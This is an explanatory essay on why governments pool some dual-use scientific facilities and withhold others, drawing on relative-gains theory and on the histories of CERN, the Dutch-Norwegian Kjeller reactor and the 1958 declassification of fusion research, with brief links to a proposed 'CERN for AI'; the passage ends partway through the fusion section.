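# Why states share some dual-use scientific infrastructure and withhold the rest

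## What governments weigh when they share a strategic facility

Dual-use scientific infrastructure includes laboratories, machines and research programmes with both civilian and military uses. A supercomputer that models the climate can also simulate a nuclear explosion, and a rocket that lifts a module into orbit shares much of its technology with a ballistic missile. Since the Second World War, governments have pooled some of these facilities and programmes, jointly paying for, governing and using them. They have withheld others by keeping the facility, its results or the means to build it from other states, at times even from close allies.

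Almost any advanced machine has some military use, so governments also weigh other factors when deciding whether to share one. Much depends on separability, or how cleanly the partners can leave the militarily useful part of a technology out of a shared project. It also matters whether outsiders can see what a machine is for, and the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have built a theory of arms control on how hard it is to tell military from civilian uses. The remaining factors are interests, above all what a government saves by sharing and what its partner could do with the gains.

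### Four things a state can share

A government that shares a facility may be sharing money, access to the machine, the results, or the knowledge of how to build it. Negotiators can trade each of these separately, so a government may offer a lot of one and little of another. For example, a power company can buy enriched uranium for years without access to the centrifuges that produced it.

Money is the least sensitive of the four. A payment reveals almost nothing about the payer's technology, and a parliament can stop it at the next budget. Many projects also accept in-kind contributions, where a member supplies finished components as its share. This keeps the spending at home and teaches the member's own firms to make the parts, so in-kind contributions involve know-how as well as money.

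Access is the right to run an experiment or a program on the machine. The owner can grant it by the hour, supervise it and revoke it, but nobody can recall results after publication. The knowledge of how to build the machine is even harder to contain. Some of it is in drawings and manufacturing methods, and some is in the people who have built one before. A partner who acquires it can build a second machine and leave the partnership.

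The same distinction between what an owner can lock up and what anyone can copy applies to AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that the owner of AI chips can physically exclude users from them, while data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. Data, algorithms and models are also non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's use leaves just as much for others. A trained model doesn't fit the older categories, because its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, are both a result of running the machine and the capability itself, so whoever copies the file has the model.

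### The cases

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members jointly fund and govern accelerators that most of them could not afford alone. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly finished components. The International Space Station combines hardware and services from the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada, and crews have lived aboard it continuously since November 2000. China has never been a partner and has built its own station.

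Fusion research tries to release energy by merging light atomic nuclei. In 1958 the leading states opened research on magnetic confinement, which holds the fuel in place with magnetic fields. They withheld much of the research on inertial confinement, which crushes a fuel pellet with lasers or particle beams and is close to weapons physics. Nuclear-armed states have also kept the supercomputers they use to simulate their warheads under national control. The established nuclear powers stopped explosive testing in the 1990s and have since relied more on simulation to maintain their warheads.

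Two further cases come from nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The United Nations never adopted it. Urenco, a company that grew out of a 1970 treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, enriches uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges could also make material for bombs, so the three governments pooled the technology and guarded it against everyone else.

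Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested several of these arrangements at once. Russian scientists worked on CERN's experiments, and Russia was a full partner in ITER and the space station.

People who want governments to develop frontier AI together (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) often appeal to this history. Sastry and colleagues, for instance, include a joint AI "megaproject" among the ways policymakers could direct computing power.

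### Splitting the bill

The most obvious reason to share a facility is that it costs too much for one state. Suppose a machine costs 10 units and is worth 4 to each state that uses it. A state that builds it alone loses 6. If two states split the cost equally, each still loses 1. If three do, each gains about 0.7.

| States sharing the cost | Each pays | Each gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 |
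| 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 3.33 | +0.67 |
| 4 | 2.50 | +1.50 |
| 5 | 2 | +2 |

If a project costs C and is worth v to each of the n members who split the cost equally, each member gains v − C/n. This gain is positive when n exceeds C/v, which is 2.5 here, so three states are enough.

The arithmetic depends on two assumptions that often don't hold for real facilities. One is that the machine stays worth 4 to each member however many join. This holds fairly well for published data but poorly for accelerator time or berths on a space station. If three members had to take turns and the machine were worth only 3 to each, each would lose a third of a unit and the project would fail.

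The other assumption is that a state has to pay to benefit. Suppose a fourth state expects the other three to build the facility anyway, and would gain 1.5 by joining. If the members publish everything and it can get the full value of 4 from the journals, it does better by staying out. If the published results are worth only 1 to it, and the rest of the value comes from hands-on access and contracts for its industry, it does better by joining. Designers of a shared laboratory therefore face an awkward trade-off, because openness reassures other governments but also weakens their reason to pay.

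Nothing guarantees that members will split the gains equally, either. Three states that each value the machine at 4 create a joint surplus of 2 (12 in value, less 10 in cost), and they can divide it in many ways that leave nobody worse off. One member could pay only 2 and keep the whole surplus while the others pay 4 each and break even. In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) argued that states face this problem in every field of international cooperation, because a treaty always has many possible versions and they must settle on one before they can enforce it. States sharing a laboratory also bargain over the site, the contracts and the votes on the governing council.

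Nuclear weapons programmes are enormously expensive, yet states that could afford them have mostly run them alone, so cost does not by itself determine what governments share.

### The partner's gain

The standard explanation for such refusals comes from realism, the school of international relations that starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises. In the 1980s a rival school, liberal institutionalism, accepted that starting point but was more hopeful about cooperation. It held that states mainly want to do well for themselves, that cheating is the chief obstacle to cooperation, and that international institutions can make cheating rarer. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. It argued that a government must also fear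 that its partner will later become an enemy, better armed because of the joint project. The government therefore considers relative gains, meaning its own gains from cooperation compared with those of its partner or rival.

Grieco put the worry into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k, which is always positive, measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap, and the state refuses when U is negative.

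Suppose a government would gain V = 10 from sharing a facility and its partner would gain W = 14. A government that counted only its own benefit would sign. If it also gives weight k to the partner's lead of 4, it signs at k = 1, because U = 10 − 1 × 4 = 6, but refuses at k = 3, because U = 10 − 3 × 4 = −2. Its decision changes at k = 2.5, where U is zero. The same gap raises the partner's U, which at k = 1 is 14 + 4 = 18, so the partner may not understand the government's reluctance.

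Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its partner's gains and its own, to be higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards an old ally, and higher in security matters than in economic ones. He also expected it to be higher for a state whose power is declining than for one on the rise, and higher when a state thinks its partner could easily convert gains into strength in another field, as can happen with dual-use technology.

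A side payment can sometimes narrow the gap. If the partner gives up 1 of its 14, perhaps by paying more of the construction bill, the gains become 11 and 13 and the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. Even at k = 3, the reluctant state now values the deal at 5. Side payments work less well when the parties can't estimate the value of what each receives, as with knowledge whose military value is unknown at signing.

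The two motives also interact. In the example of the machine that costs 10, one of the three members might have a military use for it and so value it at 6 instead of 4. With equal payments, that member gains 2.67 and the others gain 0.67 each. If the others subtract k times the gap between the favoured member's gain and their own, the deal is worth 0.67 − 2k to each of them, and they refuse it once k exceeds one third. A small saving from sharing therefore does little to offset suspicion. The favoured member could equalise the gains at 1.33 each by paying 4.67 while the others pay 2.67, but it would then have to admit why the machine is worth so much to it.

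There is some evidence that ordinary people think in these terms. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) ran a survey experiment during the trade war between China and the United States. When both countries gained, respondents wanted their own to gain more. When one gained and the other lost, concern about the partner's losses could offset that preference. Opinions about trade are quite different from a cabinet's decision about a reactor, but they suggest that a government that signs a lopsided deal may have trouble defending it at home.

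### When the gap stops mattering

Grieco's formula applies to a world with only two states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that seeking relative gains obstructs cooperation between two rivals but showed that the effect weakens quickly when there are more states. The intuition is that a state that falls slightly behind its partner may also pull well ahead of the states that stayed outside.

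Grieco's numbers can illustrate this, with a small change to his formula. Suppose that the state compares its gain of 10 with the average gain of all other states, and add one outsider that gains nothing. The average of 14 and 0 is 7, so at k = 3 the deal is worth 10 − 3 × (7 − 10) = 19 to the state. Without the outsider it was worth −2, so the state now accepts a deal it would have refused.

This holds only if the state cares equally about all the others. A government with one dangerous rival is not much reassured by outpacing a dozen harmless neighbours, and Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it, and Snidal replied with a further proof that his central result did not need those assumptions.

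Snidal's conclusion may not hold for open science. A research-fellowship summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, contends that it fails for public goods, which outsiders enjoy without paying. The cost example makes this plausible. If three states build the machine and publish everything, each member nets 0.67, while an outsider who can use all the results nets 4. The members fall behind the rest of the world, so a state that cares about its rank has one more reason to let others build the machine.

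Robert Powell's reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), addressed the source of k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains. In Powell's game, states want only to do well for themselves and may later use force against each other. When the expected losses from war are low enough to make fighting a real option, a partner's larger gain can become a military threat, and cooperation becomes difficult. When the losses would be too high for war to be worth starting, the same gain threatens nobody and the states cooperate. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from their constraints.

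Powell's later essay, *Anarchy in International Relations Theory* (1994), disputed the idea that every model of a state must contain a separate term for relative gains. Grieco's formula may be what economists call a reduced form, which records the outcome of a deeper process without describing it. On this reading, k, the formula's measure of a state's sensitivity to a gap in gains, depends on the situation rather than the state's character. The same two governments could have a k near zero for a telescope and a very high one for an enrichment plant. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but complained that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to the gap.

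Powell's version is the more useful of the two for shared facilities because it identifies something negotiators could change. They can do little about a rivalry, but they may be able to remove the part of a project that contributes to weapons. If they succeed, one state still gains more than another, but the difference is much less threatening. The practical question in any such negotiation is therefore whether that part can be separated from the rest of the project.

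A rival can benefit from the military use of a shared technology without going to war. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attack or take territory, and also influence how they resolve other disputes. A technology that strengthens one side's military can therefore weaken the other's position in those disputes, even if neither ever attacks. The two states can cooperate to limit their arms, but only until further cuts would make attack tempting. Arming to deter also makes the existing peace less valuable to the state that pays for it, which further restricts how far they can cut.

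The political scientist Steven Miller rejects the terms of the dispute over absolute and relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) discusses the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their contested border. In Miller's view, any goodwill that followed was an added benefit, but the division itself was relative because China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. This is a fair description of how states bargain over shares of a surplus. It fits a new laboratory less well than a border, since the partners are creating something new, and it leaves open Powell's question of what the winner can do with the larger share.

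### Other reasons to work with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies several motives for past cooperation between rivals on strategic technology, including saving money and managing risks that no state can handle alone. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country would be safe if only one followed that rule.

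A state with a technological lead sometimes shares what it knows because its rival's incompetence would endanger them both. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides saw the benefit and because the early devices were simple enough to describe separately, without revealing anything about the weapons.

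Rivals may also want to reduce uncertainty about each other. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own. The arrangement made surprise less likely, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

None of these examples involved a joint facility. Two governments can manage a common danger by making parallel promises and reassure each other through inspections, without paying for a shared machine. Risk and uncertainty are good reasons for rivals to talk and to exchange particular techniques, but explaining why they would build something together usually also requires the cost motive or a political one.

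A government may back a joint project to gain political influence, by binding allies together, steering another country's scientists towards peaceful work, or displaying good relations. When an American Apollo craft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in July 1975, the handshake in orbit mattered more to both governments than the experiments on board. A powerful state that backs a joint project for its own political reasons is a sponsor state, whether or not it is a member.

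A sponsor state that has no use for a facility can still make it worth building if it values the project's political effect. If a facility costs 10 and two states value its use at 4 each, they will not build it on their own, because its combined value to them is 2 less than the cost. If a sponsor values the political effect at 3, it can pay 2.5 and leave 3.75 to each of the others, so all three pay less than the project is worth to them. However, the sponsor's contribution depends on its foreign policy. If it stops valuing the political effect, the two users are short of money again, however well the facility is running.

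## How CERN was made shareable by leaving out the reactor

CERN, the model for proposals to build a "CERN for AI", is formally called the European Organization for Nuclear Research, but it has never had a nuclear reactor. It uses accelerators, which drive subatomic particles to high speeds so that physicists can study their collisions. A reactor sustains a chain reaction in uranium and can produce electricity or plutonium for bombs. In 1950, many European physicists expected a joint laboratory to have both accelerators and a reactor.

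### The idea before Florence

In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), Lew Kowarski, a nuclear physicist who took part in CERN's planning from the start, traced the laboratory to two groups that needed each other. Physicists wanted large machines, but by about 1950 no European government seemed willing to pay what it would cost to keep up with California, where an accelerator had begun producing discoveries in 1947. Politicians were looking for joint projects that would give European unity a visible form.

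The physicists and diplomats met partly by accident, through a United Nations commission that began work in 1946 on the international control of atomic energy. Governments sent physicists as experts, and they learned to work with the diplomats. One diplomat, François de Rose of France, became friendly with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb. In *Origins* (2014), de Rose recalled Oppenheimer's warning that research would soon cost more than any single European country could afford, and that Europeans would have to work in America or the Soviet Union unless they pooled their resources.

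In a message to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed an international laboratory with more money than any national one. The message did not mention nuclear physics. According to Kowarski, atomic energy posed a dilemma for the founders because it attracted public money but also attracted secrecy and made governments want to work alone. They solved this by picking a field that stayed clear of uranium fission but was close enough for its successes to help national atomic programmes. High-energy physics, the study of particles with accelerators, was the obvious candidate.

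### Rabi's resolution

In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate from Columbia University, attended UNESCO's general conference in Florence as an American delegate. With the State Department's approval, he proposed a resolution authorizing UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories in fields too costly for one country. The resolution named no field, but Rabi suggested physics, biology and computing, with accelerators as the first priority.

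The historian John Krige wrote in Physics Today (2004) that this mattered so much to European physicists because it indicated that the United States would not obstruct a physics laboratory in Western Europe. Washington had kept nuclear information even from its allies, but the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, had ended the near-monopoly that this secrecy protected.

Many Europeans thought that Rabi was also offering them a reactor, because he often named Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York as the model. Brookhaven, which nine universities ran together, was about to have both a giant accelerator and a 10-megawatt research reactor. But Rabi was interested in how Brookhaven was organized. He thought that if rival universities could share big machines there, European governments could do the same.

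Rabi insisted that a reactor would ruin the project. Governments associated reactors with atomic power, where each had its own industrial and military interests to protect and wanted a privileged relationship with Washington. Rabi expected these interests to overwhelm any willingness to pool resources. Presumably, a government that hoped to get reactor technology from the Americans on good terms had little reason to develop it with its neighbours, and some reason to keep what it learned to itself. No government could get a comparable private deal for a giant accelerator.

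### From resolution to laboratory

In December 1950 Italy pledged money for studies, and France and Belgium soon did the same, bringing the total to only about $10,000. Pierre Auger, the French physicist who headed UNESCO's science department, then recruited physicists from eight countries as consultants. Unusually, they served in a personal capacity and reported to Auger, so the technical plan took shape before governments began to negotiate. In May 1951 the consultants considered two accelerators, one as powerful as any in the world and a smaller one that could start work sooner.

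UNESCO invited all its European members to a conference in Paris that December, but the Eastern European countries did not reply. In February 1952 eleven governments signed an agreement for a provisional organization, while Britain took part as an observer. The provisional council chose Geneva as the site in October 1952, and on 1 July 1953 the member states signed the permanent Convention. By then the planners estimated the cost at 130 million Swiss francs over seven years.

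Builders broke ground in May 1954, before enough states had ratified the Convention to bring CERN into legal existence on 29 September. By then its provisional bodies had spent about 3.7 million francs, less than 3 per cent of the seven-year estimate, so governments could watch the project succeed before risking much on it. Kowarski also credited the ambition of the main machine, which gave physicists and officials something more exciting to work for than international friendship.

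### What Washington got without joining

The United States never became a member, but Krige argued that CERN served its interests, beginning with science. Alan Waterman, director of the National Science Foundation, testified in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin had all drawn on research done abroad. American officials thought that their country excelled at applying discoveries and that Europe could go on supplying the discoveries. The timing also helped, since President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb a few months before Florence, and Edward Teller, its most vocal advocate, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists in war work. Europeans could meanwhile carry on with basic research and publish it.

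CERN also gave the United States a way to follow European physics. France's atomic energy commission employed many Communist scientists, and Washington worried about leaks to the Soviet Union. At an unclassified laboratory, American visitors could find out what their colleagues were doing just by talking to them. In a State Department report of May 1950, a panel that included Rabi had recommended scientific exchange partly as a discreet way to judge the abilities of Soviet and other foreign scientists.

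The largest gain was political. The United States wanted West Germany to recover as a barrier to Communism without becoming a military threat again, so it sought to tie the country into European institutions. The Schuman Plan, which France announced a month before the Florence meeting, would do this by putting coal and steel production under joint control. CERN would do something similar for physics by letting German scientists return to leading research in a laboratory that did no military work and gave them no reactor.

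The United States was therefore CERN's sponsor state, but its influence came from giving permission, which Europeans could not get anywhere else, and not from a construction grant. Rabi asked in Paris whether Marshall Plan money, American aid for rebuilding Europe, could help start the laboratory, but he got none.

Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, thought this account gave Rabi too much credit. In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), he replied that Rabi's declaration had essentially summed up two European initiatives, one by physicists and the other by political figures around the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont. Rabi had also stepped back after Florence, remarking that "this was to be a European affair".

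Schopper is right about where the idea came from. Kowarski also describes Rabi discussing high-energy physics with the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi on the eve of the Florence statement, so even the decision to concentrate on accelerators was probably not Rabi's alone. But the idea had not been enough. De Rose, who toured European research centres in early 1950 to gather support, was received coolly in several capitals and remembered Rabi's speech as the turning point. Krige and Schopper mostly disagree about emphasis. Europeans conceived, organized and paid for the laboratory, and Rabi showed their governments that the Americans would not object.

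### The rules of the Convention

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) made Rabi's restriction law. Its second article confines the organization to accelerators, cosmic rays and related research, forbids any "concern with work for military requirements" and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. These clauses were in the original convention, before the 1971 amendments, since they also appear in the early text held by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960).

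The duty to publish applies to CERN's own work. Members must help people and technical information move between countries, but they don't have to disclose anything they think would harm their security. A government could therefore join CERN and run a secret bomb programme at home, as Britain did and France soon would.

Each member has one vote in the governing council. Most decisions need a simple majority, but major ones, such as approving a new programme, need two-thirds of all members. Admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote. Contributions depend on national income, averaged over the latest three years with available figures, and the council can cap any member's share.

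A member's share of the votes can therefore be very different from its share of the budget. Germany pays 21 per cent of the budget, according to *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* (Womersley, 2024), but has one vote in a council of 25, or 4 per cent. Suppose three countries with national incomes of 60, 30 and 10 build a machine that costs 10. In proportion to income, they pay 6, 3 and 1. If the machine is worth 4 to each of them, the richest loses 2 and should refuse. The formula works only if large countries get more out of the laboratory than small ones, which is plausible, since they have more physicists to send and more companies that can win contracts. The Convention also gives them some protection, because a member that declines to join a particular programme owes nothing towards it.

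Another clause discourages governments from waiting for others to build the machine. A country that joins late must contribute to construction costs already incurred, and its payment reduces what the other members owe. This removes most of the advantage of joining late, but a country can still save money by staying out altogether. American physicists have used CERN intensively, though their government has never paid a member's share of the costs.

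### Was the physics harmless?

A simple explanation for CERN's success is that governments had nothing to fear from sharing particle physics because it has no military use. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN*, an essay by a historian of the laboratory, comes close to this view. It describes the accelerator as very costly and of little or no direct use to the military, and nuclear energy research as too sensitive to share.

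This describes particle physics well today, but it was less obvious in 1950. Krige points out that high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research, and nobody regarded it as remote from industry and defence. Allied policy in occupied Germany reflected this. Until 1947, the Allies did not let German physicists restart the country's only cyclotron, a small accelerator built for the wartime fission programme. In August 1948 the American military government refused scientists in Göttingen a 30-million-electronvolt accelerator. The smaller of CERN's first two machines would reach 600 million electronvolts, 20 times as much.

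The scientists were even harder to separate from weapons than the machines. When Truman backed the hydrogen bomb, the accelerator laboratory at Berkeley mobilized for weapons work, and Rabi was delighted to see "the first team back in". A European laboratory that trained particle physicists was also training people whom a weapons programme might recruit. CERN even ran a study group on fusion in the late 1950s. According to Kowarski, the founders had wanted a field whose successes would help national atomic programmes.

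CERN's founders left out what governments were competing for most directly, fissile material and experience of building and running reactors, although they could not promise that the physics would stay harmless. The ban on military work and the duty to publish made the remaining research easier for outsiders to check. CERN's work was separable from the more sensitive nuclear work partly because of the nature of accelerators and partly because the founders designed it to be.

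Cost also mattered, because no European country was willing to pay for a leading accelerator alone, while several were already paying for their own reactors. The accelerator was both less sensitive and harder to afford than a reactor, so CERN's success cannot show whether sensitivity or cost mattered more.

### The reactor that two countries did share

Governments could share a reactor, as the Netherlands and Norway showed when they built one together at Kjeller, near Oslo. It first sustained a chain reaction on 30 June 1951, according to IFE, the Norwegian institute that grew out of the project. At that time, CERN did not have even a provisional organization.

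The Netherlands and Norway each had something the other needed. The Dutch government had bought ten tons of uranium oxide in 1939, which sat undiscovered in a Delft basement throughout the German occupation. Norway produced heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. *Splitting atoms together* (Kleemans and Wilschut, 2023) describes how the Norwegians had almost finished a reactor by early 1950 but had no fuel for it. The Dutch physicist Hans Kramers, also an early promoter of CERN, then arrived looking for a partner, and the two sides agreed immediately. Britain later took the Dutch uranium oxide in exchange for finished uranium metal.

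They still needed American consent. Oppenheimer advised Kramers to approach the State Department instead of fellow scientists, and the department raised no objection. In June 1950, the month of Rabi's resolution, the US Atomic Energy Commission declined to help but did not oppose what it called "modest developments". But the State Department discouraged the partners from seeking more help from France, whose leading nuclear physicist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist.

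Kjeller was also very open. A Yugoslav visitor, Dragoslav Popović, measured how readily uranium-235 splits when neutrons of different energies hit it, using uranium that a Dutch machine had enriched. The equivalent American data were still secret, and the publication of his results caused a minor uproar.

Rabi's argument therefore fails as a general rule about reactors, but he was making a prediction about a large laboratory shared by Britain, France, West Germany and others. Kjeller had two small partners with complementary supplies, and Kramers's committee had rejected nuclear weapons. The reactor's planned output was little more than 100 kilowatts, roughly a hundredth of Brookhaven's. Washington could tolerate a reactor of that size, and neither partner had much to fear from the other.

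The way the partnership ended offers Rabi some support. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which allowed the United States to share nuclear technology and materials with other countries. Kleemans and Wilschut regard this as the beginning of the end for the Dutch-Norwegian collaboration. Rabi would have predicted roughly that outcome once governments could deal with Washington directly. However, the University of Amsterdam's *The Dutch-Norwegian hunt for atomic secrets* (2025), a summary of Kleemans's doctoral thesis, attributes the cutback of the work in 1961 to stricter political oversight. Both explanations could be true, since ministers usually pay more attention to research once it becomes valuable.

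Norway's later dealings also show the danger CERN avoided. In 1959 Gunnar Randers, who led the Norwegian side of the Kjeller project, helped push through a sale of heavy water for Israel's Dimona reactor, which became the centre of its nuclear weapons programme. The public had no chance to scrutinize the deal.

### Who will pay for the next machine

CERN's present difficulty is almost entirely financial. Its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, is a 27-kilometre ring that shut down in mid-2026 for an upgrade and is due to run again from 2030 to 2041. CERN wants to follow it with the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre ring that would first collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. In May 2026 the CERN Council's *Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) endorsed this as the preferred next collider. The resolution describes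 the strategy as a scientific vision and commits no member to funding it. The council asked CERN's managers to seek pledges so that it can decide by 2028.

The collider would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). That is about eleven times CERN's annual budget, and even if CERN spreads the cost over many years, it will be several billion short. A reduced design would save only about 15 per cent, because more than a third of the cost is digging the tunnel.

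Germany, the largest contributor, has been the most openly sceptical. In May 2024 its research ministry, the BMBF (2024), told a meeting of physicists that the collider "has to be considered as not affordable". Research Professional News put Germany's expected share at €4–5 billion out of about €16 billion, or 25 to 31 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent it pays now. Germany was still hesitant in October 2026, when WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported on a campaign by CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, to persuade European governments. Thomson pointed to possible industrial benefits, such as better superconductors, while defence and ageing populations competed for the same budgets.

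Private donors have been more forthcoming. Donors including the entrepreneurs Xavier Niel and John Elkann, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and a fund named after Eric and Wendy Schmidt have pledged a total of about €860 million. According to CERN Courier's *Private donors pledge support for FCC* (2026), they are the first private donors to agree to support one of CERN's flagship projects.

CERN also hopes for money for its new collider from countries outside its membership, though not from Russia, with which it has ended its cooperation. The United States contributed about half a billion dollars to the LHC after cancelling its own giant collider in 1993 (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). CERN still had to cut some 800 permanent staff to absorb the LHC's cost. China's particle physicists now want to join the new project, and the country's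 2026–30 financial plan omits their own proposal for a similar machine. But they don't yet have their government's support for joining, and they intend to revive the Chinese collider if CERN has not approved its own by 2029.

Some members are also cutting back the existing programme. *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reported that Britain's research funding agency had withdrawn support for an upgrade to LHCb, one of the LHC's experiments. The Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi were among the scientists who condemned the decision.

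## How fusion research was split into an open half and a secret half

CERN's founders avoided the most sensitive nuclear work by choosing a different field. Governments instead divided fusion research, opening their work on magnetic confinement and keeping much of their work on inertial confinement secret.

### Two ways to confine the fuel

Fusion fuel is usually a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes temperatures of about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it would cool quickly if it touched a solid wall.

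A reactor has to keep the plasma together long enough for many nuclei to fuse. As a rule of thumb, the fuel's density n (in nuclei per cubic centimetre) multiplied by its confinement time τ (in seconds) must reach about 100 trillion:

n × τ ≈ 10¹⁴

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) still compares machines by the Lawson parameter, the product of fuel density and confinement time. Designers can reach the same value by holding thin fuel for a long time or dense fuel for an instant.

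Magnetic confinement uses low-density fuel. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so coils around a ring-shaped vessel can keep the plasma off the walls. At a density of 10¹⁴ particles per cubic centimeter, about 250,000 times thinner than air, the plasma must stay confined for one second.

Inertial confinement uses dense fuel, held together briefly by its own inertia. Lasers or particle beams heat the surface of a fuel pellet so that this outer layer blasts outwards, and the recoil crushes the rest. If the density reaches 10²⁵, a hundredth of a billionth of a second is enough by the same rule, although practical designs need a wider margin.

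A hydrogen bomb also relies on inertia. An atomic explosion compresses and ignites fusion fuel, which burns before it can disperse. John Nuckolls, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, treats the hydrogen bomb and laser fusion as one history. His *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF* (2007) begins with the bomb-driven fusion explosions of the early 1950s and ends with preparations for small ones driven by lasers.

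Weapons designers can learn how matter behaves inside a warhead from experiments that compress a fuel pellet to similar densities. A magnetic machine never comes near those densities. Its neutrons could in principle turn uranium into plutonium, but no machine of the 1950s produced enough to matter.

### The opening of 1958

At first, governments kept both kinds of fusion research secret. Soviet work on magnetic confinement began in 1950 with the physicists Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov (Smirnov, *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*, 2009). Britain and the United States had their own programmes, closely tied to their work on hydrogen bombs. In 1955 American officials would confirm only that their project existed and where its staff worked (US Department of Energy, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present*, 2002).

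The Soviet Union was the first to speak openly about its fusion research, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of its atomic programme, lectured in 1956 at Harwell, Britain's main civilian nuclear laboratory. ITER's *60 years ago* recounts that some 300 physicists learned there that Soviet scientists had been pursuing much the same approaches as the British and Americans. Britain and the United States began sharing fusion research with each other that year, but not yet with anyone else.

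Britain's ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, was by far the largest fusion device of its time. It emitted neutrons, which seemed to show that the plasma was hot enough for fusion. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, gave reporters an optimistic assessment but soon had to publish a retraction. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago*, the embarrassment helped bring fusion research out of secrecy.

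On 30 August 1958 the American and British delegations to a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva announced that their governments were declassifying their research on controlled fusion. The Soviet Union also presented its work there. According to the Department of Energy's list, the American decision kept secret any fusion device with a weapons application.

The historian Barbara Hof writes in *Fusion divided* (2025) that scientists discovered at the conference that the three countries had duplicated much of one another's work, using very similar methods. They were also much further from a reactor than they had hoped. One member of the Harwell team came home thinking that any short cut was something they "might as well dismiss as fantasy".

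Governments could open magnetic fusion research because they could describe the machines without revealing how nuclear bombs worked. Secrecy about the machines had also lost most of its value, because each country's rivals already knew the main ideas and no country had a working reactor to protect.

### Why Europe did not build a CERN for fusion

The governments that opened their fusion research in 1958 shared results, which is much easier than sharing a machine. CERN considered going further, and Hof used CERN and British archives to find out why it didn't.

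CERN's managers were interested in fusion partly because they expected to finish their large accelerator in 1960 and worried that the engineers who had built it would leave. John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the accelerator, had relevant experience with magnets and brought European fusion researchers together in March 1958. Meanwhile François de Rose, by then president of the CERN Council, was discussing cooperation with Euratom, the atomic energy community that six European countries had founded in 1957. Euratom had a large budget and a mandate to develop nuclear power.

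In May, Adams and CERN's director-general, Cornelis Bakker, worked out a plan with Euratom for a joint study group, which could recommend a European fusion centre. Some of CERN's scientific advisers had doubts. Werner Heisenberg of Germany pointed out that plasma physics would need an expensive new machine. Patrick Blackett of Britain thought fusion went beyond basic research and could lead to disputes over patents. They agreed to the group after its supporters promised it could leave out practical applications, and Bakker drafted a press release.

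He never sent it, because on 20 June the CERN members outside Euratom blocked the plan. Britain led the opposition. It had the strongest fusion programme of any CERN member, while France and Italy were behind and hoped collaboration would help them catch up. Britain also disliked Euratom and preferred a looser body, the European Nuclear Energy Agency.

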